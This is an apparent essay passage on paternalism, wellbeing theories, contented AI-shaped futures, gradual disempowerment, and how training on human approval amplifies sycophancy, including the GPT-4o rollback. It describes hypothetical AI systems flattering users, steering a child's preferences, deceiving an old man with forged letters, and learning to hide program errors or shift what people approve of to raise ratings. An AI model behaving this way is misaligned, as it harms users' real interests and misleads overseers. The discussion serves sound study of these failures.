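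The endorsement condition also needs to specify which endorsements count. Ronald Dworkin allowed that interference might improve a person's life if they came to endorse the result, but not if the method had damaged their ability to think critically about it. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that his limits on later endorsement are arbitrary. It adds that he concentrates on deeply held convictions, whereas people often hold convictions they haven't thought much about, which the law inevitably helps to form. An AI system that talks to someone every day from childhood could shape these convictions much more than the law does.

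The economist Robert Sugden has a more radical reason for not judging people's choices. Many behavioural economists want to correct people's mistakes by working out what they would choose without biases. Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with no basis in psychology. Suppose Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. He hasn't misunderstood anything about either food, and there may be no answer to which one he *really* prefers.

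Sugden concludes that economists should ask how much opportunity people have, instead of trying to measure welfare for an imaginary benevolent planner. His reason, as *Taking psychology seriously* summarises it, is that having more opportunity is in each person's interest whether or not their preferences make sense. Marta is doing very well by this standard, as she is by Nussbaum's.

But opportunity isn't the same as contentment. If the last human orchestra closed because nobody wanted to join it, everyone would have one opportunity fewer, even if nobody minded. So under Sugden's approach, a contented future isn't automatically a good one. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* agrees with much of his criticism but argues that people also care about *how* they come to choose, because they value a sense of agency. Ines could have gone back to the cello on any day of those eighteen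 years, so an account of her options alone would leave out how she was steered.

Anyone who denies that the contented future is a loss needs the stronger claim that a life can fail only by the standards of the person living it. Mill sometimes sounds as if he believes this, as when he says that a person's way of laying out their existence is best "because it is his own mode." The best argument for it is that every other standard seems to belong to somebody else. If Marta understands all the facts and still prefers cards, a critic who says carving is better may just be reporting what the critic would enjoy or admire.

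But this is a theory of wellbeing, and respect for people's freedom doesn't show that it is true. It is close to the desire-satisfaction view and faces the same objections from Heathwood's complacency pill and Nussbaum's malnourished villagers. Most people who say "who are you to judge?" about card players would not say it about those villagers.

### If nobody can avoid influencing the choice

A developer who accepts that people should run their own lives still has to decide what an assistant suggests first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued in 2003 that some such influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a company has to either enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically or leave them out until they ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that since any arrangement makes some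 choices more likely than others, we may as well pick arrangements that help people reach their own goals. Even if a wellbeing mode is optional, somebody has to decide whether it is on by default.

Every arrangement has some influence, but not all influence is equal. A cafeteria counter is the same for everyone and stays where it is, while an AI system can keep adjusting what it shows a particular person until something works. The Cosmos Institute points out that a person can easily ignore one nudge but can't realistically avoid hundreds of personalised ones. It also argues that a good-enough suggestion makes people less likely to start thinking about what they want. So a defender of free choice has reason to prefer defaults that are visible, easy to change and unlikely to cut deliberation short. This preference isn't neutral either, because it depends on valuing independent thought.

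The philosopher Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagines a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. The man has enough food and can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Nobody interferes with these choices, but he isn't autonomous, because none of them matters much. For Raz, autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, the mental abilities to choose among them, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

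Raz opposed coercing people for their own good in most cases, but he thought governments should help keep good options available. On his view, a future with a million entertaining programmes and nothing demanding to do might leave its citizens with very little autonomy. Quong would object to taxing people to keep orchestras open. Still, anybody who opposes paternalism *because* autonomy is valuable has to care whether people have anything worth choosing, and that is difficult without some view about what is worth choosing.

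### Marta and Daniel

The anti-paternalist view is strongest in Marta's case. She has tried both lives, nobody has manipulated her, and good alternatives remain open. It would be wrong to force her to carve, and a stranger should hesitate before saying that she is worse off for having stopped. Objective-list theorists can still think she is missing some achievement, but they have to trust their own judgement over hers, even though she has more experience of the choice.

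Daniel wouldn't want this defence. He thinks his life went badly, so the claim that only a person's own standards matter supports calling it a failure, at least if we go by what he thinks at fifty. Feinberg observes that someone can regret a choice without wishing they had been forced to choose differently, and this may well be true of Daniel. He wishes someone had argued with him, which Mill would have encouraged, not that someone had confiscated his phone. An assistant that told him he had been unfair to his brother wouldn't have been paternalistic, because he could have disagreed and carried on.

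### Tomas and Ines

If Tomas didn't agree to what his apartment does, anti-paternalists should be among its harshest critics. Whoever has the software forge his daughter's letters to keep him cheerful is deceiving him for his own good, as the doctor deceived the widow. Treating his happiness as beyond criticism would protect the person deceiving him rather than Tomas himself.

The case changes if Tomas asked for all of it. Feinberg thinks people may consent even to treatments that permanently remove some of their ability to choose, if their consent is voluntary and fully informed. As Arneson explains, Feinberg also thinks a choice needs to be *more* voluntary when the harm it risks is greater or harder to reverse. Clicking "accept" on moving day might be enough consent for the lighting, but hardly for a lifetime of drugs and forged letters. If Tomas understood and wanted all this, Feinberg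 would have to let him have it, though he could still think it was a terrible idea.

Ines's case is the hardest for the anti-paternalist view. At thirty she has a right to go on composing games, and it would be wrong to force her to take cello lessons. But something may still have gone wrong earlier. The software began steering her when she was twelve, and Feinberg thinks parents have a duty to keep as many of a child's important options open as they can until the child is old enough to choose. Stopping the software from replacing her lessons would have been an ordinary part of a parent's job.

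The other two defences are no stronger. Outsiders who have seen the software's records may know more than Ines about why she prefers the games. Judging her life only by her own standards has the same problem as Bruckner's test, because the software helped form those standards. Changing the software could fix this for the next twelve-year-old without overriding Ines's preferences. It would restrict the developers but leave the child freer to find out what she likes.

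### When free choices add up badly

People can also choose freely, without manipulation, and end up with something they themselves would reject. Suppose a hundred people go to a weekly dance. For each of them, the evening is worth one point for every ten people who come, so it is worth 10 when everybody does. An evening at home with an entertaining AI is worth 6. One wet week only fifty people turn up, and each gets 5 points, less than they would have had at home. The following week most of them stay in, and soon nobody comes.

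Everyone now has a pleasant evening worth 6 points, and each person is right to stay home, because dancing alone is worth only 0.1. But they would all rather have the dance back. Something similar may help explain why some people who use a social media platform would prefer that it didn't exist.

Mill discussed a problem like this in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Factory workers might all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, but no one worker could safely cut their hours alone. He thought a law could be justified because it would carry out the workers' judgement about their own interests instead of overruling it. Arneson likewise says that restrictions aren't paternalistic if they are meant to carry out people's own view of what is good for them. If a few of the hundred really did prefer staying in, a rule requiring them to attend would interfere with them for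 the sake of the others, which needs a different justification. The rest could call the empty hall a loss without any paternalism, because they would be judging it by their own preferences.

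## The view that a happy and free future could still lose most of its value

A future might fall far short of what was possible even if nobody in it missed anything and everyone was free to live as they liked. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend this view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI, published the essay. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "eutopia" for a future nearly as good as any that humanity could realistically reach, and they think we are unlikely to reach one unless people deliberately aim for it.

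### Measuring a future by a gamble

To say that a future has lost most of its value, we need some way of putting numbers on futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill start by fixing two points. Early human extinction, with no worthwhile successor, counts as 0. The best feasible future counts as 1, and it is good enough that only one in ten thousand of the ways things might go would be better. They place every other future by comparing it with a gamble between these two:

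value of a future = p, if having that future for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of early extinction

A future worth 30% of the best is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of early extinction. A eutopia is worth more than 90% of the best, and a "mostly-great" future more than 50%. Anyone who thinks a future has lost most of its value must therefore think a coin toss between the best future and early extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

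The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares a guaranteed, very pleasant future with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. It acknowledges that our intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but argues that they are mistaken. Nobody alive today would die in an extinction that far off, so fear for ourselves or our children can't explain the preference.

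The measure is about which prospect is better, and someone could think the gamble is better but still think it very wrong to take it on everyone's behalf. It also works only for people who can rank any two prospects and do so consistently. If you think a world full of music and a world full of science can't be compared, the method gives you no number for either.

### Common-sense utopia and easygoing liberalism

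The very pleasant future in these comparisons is usually common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a hundred billion people at any one time, living on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little. Marta could live there happily, and the description doesn't exclude Ines.

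Many people would be satisfied with this. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that what matters is whether people get to live the lives they want, whatever those are, so abundance and freedom are more or less enough. An easygoing liberal thinks common-sense utopia is at least mostly great, which goes further than saying that people have a right to choose such a life.

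Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that societies often fail to notice their worst flaws. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today tens of billions of animals a year live miserably on factory farms, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. An easygoing liberal can accept this and reply that a rich enough society would end factory farming, since people could have the same food without it.

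So the argument depends on finding flaws that getting richer wouldn't fix, and one of these is small size. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, then a perfect society that filled our galaxy would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Common-sense utopia is smaller still. Nobody in it would complain about its size, because the additional people who could have lived would never have existed.

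Another possible flaw is that most ways of using resources may be much less valuable than the best ways. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have done so, but they think his remark is some evidence of how far the best experiences exceed ordinary ones. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about value, because people may remember their best moments inaccurately, and an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as good. But if minds very different from ours could have far better experiences, the hedonist's complaint about a civilization of Martas becomes stronger.

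### One low score can ruin the total

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They give an example with six scores:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02

The average score is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02 because one score is 0.03. They also suppose that a future has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is then about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others has a product of 0.034, compared with about 0.48 for one that beats 99.9% of them.

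Multiplying the factors gives a very different result from adding them. Multiplying seems right in some cases. A world of happy, free people who are all copies of one another seems to have lost more than a sixth of its value, and severe depression can spoil a life in which everything else is going well. But it seems wrong in cases like Marta's, whose lunches with her sister didn't become worth less when she gave up carving. The model also treats the factors as independent, although a society wise enough to protect autonomy might be better than average at the other things too. And since no factor can fall below 0, the model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

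The example does show how common-sense utopia could do well on nearly everything we would think to check, and so seem nearly perfect, yet still score badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people tend to believe one more improvement would make their lives almost ideal, then find plenty more to improve once they have it. The same tendency may make a near-best future look closer than it is.

### Happiness machines and a world of striving

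A future could also go badly wrong because its inhabitants had the wrong theory of wellbeing. Today, people can often ignore disagreements about wellbeing because the same actions are good for someone under different theories. Curing someone's illness, for example, usually makes them feel better, gets them something they want and lets them see more of their friends. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this overlap would break down in a civilization that could design new kinds of minds.

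Suppose such a civilization uses its resources to build "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow or change. This may be close to the best possible future if hedonism is true, but it has lost almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true.

Now suppose it decides against the machines and fills its worlds with people who strive, make discoveries, write symphonies and love one another. An objective-list theorist would consider this a very good future. But if only experience counts, most of those resources would be wasted, because the same energy and matter could have supported far more bliss.

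So choosing the more dignified-looking world isn't a safe option. A civilization could hedge by giving half its resources to each kind of world. If value is proportional to resources, it would get roughly half of what was possible whichever theory is true. That avoids the worst mistake but barely counts as mostly great. People in common-sense utopia probably wouldn't do even this. They would have whatever mixture of pleasure and achievement they liked, and it would be a coincidence if that mixture was close to the best on any of the theories.

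### Averaging over the theories

Someone who can't decide between the theories might try averaging across them. In an invented example, Leila has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.4 in hedonism and 0.3 each in desire-satisfaction theory and objective-list theory. She is judging a future in which people feel superb and get nearly everything they want, but understand and achieve very little. She thinks it would be worth 0.9 as much as the best future if hedonism is true, 0.8 if desire-satisfaction theory is true, and 0.1 if objective-list theory is true.

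(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.63

By this calculation the future is mostly great. But Leila also thinks there is a 30% chance that it has lost nine tenths of its value. A second future worth 0.63 on all three theories would have the same average without that risk, and many people would prefer it.

The result also depends heavily on how good "superb" is. If people's days were merely pleasant, like Marta's, a hedonist might value this future at 0.05 instead of 0.9, and the average would fall to 0.29.

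More seriously, the calculation treats the gap in value between extinction and the best future as equally large on every theory. This is like averaging prices in dollars, yen and pounds as if one of each were worth the same. Leila's average falls to about 0.24 if the gap is ten times as large on the objective-list theory as on the other two, and rises to about 0.84 if it is ten times as large on hedonism instead. In both cases, her estimates of how likely each theory is and how well the future does by its standards stay the same.

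Philosophers disagree about how to set these exchange rates, or whether there are any. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple method of scoring extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a theory with no limit to value, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If that future still scores 1, a gain of any fixed size scores less than a billionth of what it did before, and the theory barely affects our choices about such gains. It would be absurd for a discovery about the size of the universe to have that effect.

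Moorhouse and MacAskill then try several methods on a choice between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple method strongly favours the cautious plan. A method that adjusts the theories so that value varies equally on each favours the cautious plan only slightly, and one that compares the theories directly in pairs favours the bold plan. The theories here are forms of utilitarianism that differ on whether value has limits, but the difficulty is the same for theories of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that theories with no upper limit on value should get extra weight when every option is better than extinction. If that's right, 0.63 is probably too high for a small, comfortable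 world, though Leila couldn't work that out from her numbers alone.

### When a shortfall becomes permanent

A shortfall does much less damage if it ends. Suppose a civilization lasts a million years and spends the first thousand achieving 30% of the value it could have achieved. It loses 0.07% of its total potential value if it does as well as possible from then on, but 70% if it stays at that level.

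Permanence is central to Nick Bostrom's account of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He counts something as an existential catastrophe if it permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, even if everyone survives. One of his categories is permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In another, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that only a small part of the possible value is realized and nobody can later fix the flaw.

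A contented future could fit either category. If people became comfortable and let research stop, the result would be permanent stagnation, however pleasant. If their AI systems developed every useful technology and used it to supply card tables and composing games forever, the result might be flawed realization. Bostrom acknowledges that identifying flawed realization requires a value judgement, so a hedonist and an objective-list theorist could disagree about which futures qualify.

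No society has come close to keeping the same way of life for a million years, but MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in the series, that advanced AI could remove many of the usual causes of change. One cause is that children grow up with different values from their parents. In future, most new minds may be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if all the citizens had preferences that made them loyal. A society without a dictator could also pass on its values this way if it liked them.

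People might also edit their own desires. Someone could make sure they kept obeying a favourite teacher and kept wanting to, and they would then have no wish to undo the change. Once a civilization had made nearly every useful discovery, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have lasting effects of this kind. That depends on AI bringing an explosion of new technology and on people using it to make their own arrangements last, and both are hard to forecast.

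### Gradual disempowerment

People could also keep their comforts but lose the power to change course. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without any AI system rebelling. In outline, their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
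2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. A company that gets rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence the laws about replacing workers.
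6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect what happens, and they may not be able to meet even their basic needs.

The second step is easy to overlook because human work has always been necessary. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. About 60% of US national income goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living off taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

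In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or the government pays everyone an income. The economy grows quickly, but almost all of it eventually goes to computing projects unrelated to human purposes. AI systems serve as people's colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues say this cultural change isn't obviously bad in itself but would leave people far less able to steer their culture. They regard the economic change as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's standard of living falls.

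How much value this loses depends on what people would have done with the power. The future would lose little if they would have spent the extra wealth on more card tables, but it could lose most of its potential value if they would have worked out what was worth doing and then done it. The milder version also may not last. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy while entertaining virtual worlds and mood-lifting drugs stay cheap, so people might feel fine until quite late. This supports Shulman's doubt, in his reply to Christiano, about whether a comfortable world could remain stable after its people had lost the power to correct it.

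### Would satisfied people want anything different?

A society of people like Daniel would demand change out of regret. If everyone had Ines's software instead, some people might still be curious about orchestras, but nobody would feel they had lost one.

Moral progress has often depended on complaints. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and striking. Chickens, people who were never born, and minds designed to enjoy being servants can't do that. We could add the cellist Ines might have become. If a future's main flaw is that its people could have had much better lives, the people best placed to object don't exist.

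A satisfied person could still change their mind because of an argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less likely than it sounds, since most people don't seem very interested in finding out whether their values are mistaken. In their example, you might suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince you to give the money for your partner's birthday present to strangers, but you would probably buy the present anyway. They also compare explaining such conclusions to ordinary people with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

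### Contented people may still reflect and experiment

Satisfied people can still be curious. Rawls thought people tend to move on to harder activities as their abilities develop. A society doesn't need everyone to do so. If one person in a thousand in common-sense utopia were restless, that would be a hundred million people. They could try other ways of living and tell everyone else what they found.

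Advanced AI could also help each person examine their values far more thoroughly than anyone can today, and could clear up many disagreements that come from mistakes about facts. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes the "long reflection", an idea that MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted. It is a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and takes its time working out what the most flourishing society would be. The early years of a long reflection might look much like common-sense utopia. Marta's society could be in one, since its people know about other ways of living and can still take them up.

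People who had everything they wanted for themselves might also spend more on improving the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but don't think it is strong. They estimate that billionaires, who already have more than they could need, give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of their roughly $800 billion in annual investment income. Some people would also rather own another galaxy than improve one. More reflection might not lead people to agree, either, because people who start with similar views can reach very different ones if they reflect for long enough in slightly different ways.

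These doubts suggest that a contented society might not find the best future, but they don't show that it would stay as it was. Whether it changes depends on whether the curious minority can act on what it learns, and there may be no such minority if parents and software choose children's wants in advance.

### If value has a ceiling

Much of the case against common-sense utopia depends on the assumption that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. If value instead has a ceiling, and one solar system full of excellent lives reaches 80% of it, then common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the possible value, and settling 20 billion galaxies could add at most the other 20%.

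A ceiling on how good a future can be fits most people's intuitions much better. Without one, a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this can seem fanatical, but think most ways of adding a ceiling don't help.

If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain enormous numbers of other civilizations, then humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small part, even a curve that eventually flattens is nearly straight, so twice as much is again about twice as good. To avoid this result, the ceiling has to apply to what humanity adds.

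The next difficulty is how to count bad things. Suppose good and bad things each have their own ceiling, and a civilization has spread to 10²² stars. If one part in 10²² of what it does is bad, that adds up to one star system of misery. If one star system of good lives gets more than halfway to the good ceiling, then the same amount of misery gets more than halfway to the bad one, so this almost perfect civilization would be worth less than 0.5.

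We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough good galaxies to cancel them out. Under this method, that future would be no better than extinction, but adding a single utopian star system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this very implausible.

The objection about one star system of misery is a problem for anyone who wants humanity to spread across the universe. It is a much weaker objection to common-sense utopia, which is small and contains hardly any suffering. An easygoing liberal could accept separate ceilings and still say that common-sense utopia is mostly great, while worrying about what would happen if it grew. But a ceiling on the total doesn't make individual lives any better, so if Ines and everyone like her are missing most of what would make their lives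 go well, their society may be far below the ceiling.

### A good life for everyone

Someone might also doubt that the size of the future matters much. If everyone who ever lives has an excellent life, empty galaxies aren't a misfortune for anyone. On this view, common-sense utopia already has most of what matters. Total utilitarians would disagree, because they think creating another happy person makes the world better. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

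This reply answers the complaint about empty galaxies, but only if the lives are good. Everyone in common-sense utopia is stipulated to be happy and free, which is enough for a good life according to some theories of wellbeing but not others.

People who accept the low scores needn't think common-sense utopia would be bad. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best makes it sound hollow. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

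A reader named Rafael asked in the same thread why anyone should aim for the very best futures when the *Better Futures* essays suggest we would probably miss. He compared society to a ship and thought it would be wiser to improve the ship, so that it reliably moved towards better waters, than to steer for one small island. Moorhouse agreed that a plan with a slim chance of greatness and a likely bad outcome could be wrong even if it had the highest expected value. He hopes that aiming high and making steady improvements will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. The two approaches could conflict if a society that was happy as it was had to give up some of its comfort to reach something better.

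## How training on approval can move a system away from people's interests

Developers can build a flattering assistant like Daniel's without anyone wanting one. A slight preference for flattery over frankness among the people who rate answers may be enough, because later steps in training can turn a small difference in ratings into a large difference in behaviour.

### From a slight preference to a habit

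Suppose developers have two possible answers to Daniel's message about the quarrel with his brother. Answer A tells him he has every right to be hurt. Answer B tells him his brother has a point. They show both to a large group of raters, and 60% prefer A.

The developers use choices like these to train a reward model, the program that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula:

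P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, this gives 50%. To give 60%, A's score has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. So far, the reward model describes the raters accurately.

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The strength of the penalty is β. If training strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty, the result is:

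new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

If A and B were equally likely before, A is now exp(0.405/β) times as likely as B. With β = 1, that is 1.5 to 1, the same split as among the raters. With β = 0.2 it is about 8 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it is about 58 to 1. At β = 0.1, the assistant would take Daniel's side about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred the other answer.

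The effect also depends on how often the model gave answer A before training. If it gave A once in a hundred times, the same training would raise that to about 37%. If it gave A once in ten thousand times, it would still give A less than 1% of the time after training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often exactly when the agreeing answers from the original model tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than its other answers. Here r is the reward an answer receives, and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model.

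Even if raters prefer flattery in most comparisons, training on their approval may not make it more common. Suppose a flattering answer competes with three frank ones. Raters prefer it to two of them by 60 to 40, but the third is so clear and kind that they prefer that one by 90 to 10. The flattering answer's score minus each frank answer's score is 0.405, 0.405 and −2.197, which average about −0.46. The frank answers therefore score higher on average, and light training would make flattery rarer. Under heavier training, the highest scores count for more, so a few exceptionally well-liked flattering answers could reverse a result like this.

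Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the team generated several fresh replies and kept the one with the highest score, choosing from more replies made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

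### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

Even if raters made no mistakes, a reward model would imitate them imperfectly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied the effect of optimizing heavily for such a model's score. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the score from the large model rose for a while and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

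Training on approval can move a system away from people's interests because a high score doesn't always mean a good answer. The highest-scoring of four answers is probably good, but if you choose from ten thousand, you are more likely to get one whose score is too high.

A better reward model would reduce this problem, but a perfect one would still reproduce whatever mistakes the raters make.

### Effects that come later

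Raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it. Suppose Daniel's assistant praises his restaurant plan, and he gives the conversation the highest rating. If the restaurant fails two years later, the rating doesn't change.

The developers could ask him again after two years, but by then he might have had two thousand conversations with the assistant, and it would be hard to tell which of them had contributed to the failure. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Training tends to rely on ratings of individual answers because they are plentiful and easy to collect, while feedback about long-term outcomes is rare and noisy.

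### Effects that raters never see

Waiting longer wouldn't help with things the rater never finds out. Daniel's brother doesn't rate the conversation about the quarrel, and Daniel may never learn how his brother felt when he stopped calling.

Raters can also miss problems in the answer itself. Suppose an assistant writes two versions of a program that calculates loan repayments, and both fail for some customers. The first shows an error message when it fails, while the second hides the error and shows a believable number. A rater who only watches the programs run will probably prefer the second, even though it is more dangerous. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that unless developers take special measures, training on ratings can reward a system for hiding information, flattering people and sounding authoritative.

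### Changing the person who rates

Carroll and colleagues focus on AI systems that can change what people approve of. In their example, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories in his natural state, but in his influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them all the time. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

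The first time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he is still in his natural state and gives it −100. After that he is a conspiracy theorist and gives each one +100. The total is therefore −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If training adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him scores better than leaving him alone whenever training covers more than two steps. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time work roughly like this.

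Bob really does approve of what he sees, so the system doesn't have to deceive anyone about how satisfied he is. We would object to how he came to approve of it.

One remedy is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start, which protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he drifts away from conspiracy theories, it will bring him back. Judging everything by what he wants at the end is worse, because the system is then rewarded for converting him even if training covers only a single step.

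Training over shorter periods would protect Bob, but it can do harm in other cases. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less later, so a system that learns only from today's clicks will show too much of it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube looked into training over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Each of the eight objectives compared either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often has to do nothing. One of the cautious objectives allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Bob's two versions disagree about everything, so under this objective the system can't do anything for him.

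We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. Suppose a child hates her first piano lesson and rates it −100, then comes to love playing and rates every later lesson +100. The arithmetic is the same as Bob's, but many parents would be pleased. Ines's software made the opposite change, away from a difficult instrument. The twelve-year-old who wanted the cello and the thirty-year-old who wants composing games would judge that change differently. Someone has to decide which of them to listen to, and that raises the disputes about adaptive preferences and upbringing again.

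Bob's case shows that training can reward this kind of influence, but it doesn't show that any particular system has learned to use it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of two-state cases like this one, influence increases total reward over a long enough period if people give higher ratings on average afterwards. The initial drop in ratings happens once, while the gains continue. But a system also has to come across the influence during training, and a chat assistant trained on ratings of single conversations has little opportunity to discover how to cause a change that takes years. The worry applies more to a companion app trained on whether people are still using it a year later.

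### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how an approval signal can cause problems even when it is only one part of training. OpenAI uses several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also changed the model's memory and how up to date its data was.

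We can use the formula with invented numbers to see how adding one signal might matter. Suppose OpenAI's existing signals score a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the model would give the frank answer about 7 times as often as the flattering one. Now add a signal from clicks that scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, about what a 60–40 preference would produce. The total now favours flattery by 0.2, so the model would give the flattering answer about 7 times as often as the frank one. The developers haven't removed any of the signals that discouraged flattery, but the new signal outweighs them.

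OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. In the user trial, OpenAI looked at users' clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These are approval signals too, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also generally looked good, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy.

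OpenAI first limited the damage by changing the model's standing instructions, then took about a day to restore the old version. It has since said that problems with a model's personality can block a release, even when user tests look good.

### How often raters really prefer agreement

Agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do. If Daniel says that restaurants are expensive to open, a good assistant should agree, and raters are right to reward it for this.

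In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate good agreement from bad. They examined three collections of human ratings and had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. Leaving out the ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in Daniel's example. In Community Alignment, which covers raters in five countries, there was hardly any difference.

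But much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right. When users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, the results varied by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers on a public website, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. The difference was about 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the *less* agreeable answer did slightly better.

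Approval can track people's interests fairly well or quite badly, depending on who gives it and what the developers ask them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it is a reason to worry about training on clicks from ChatGPT users, who rate answers to questions they asked themselves.

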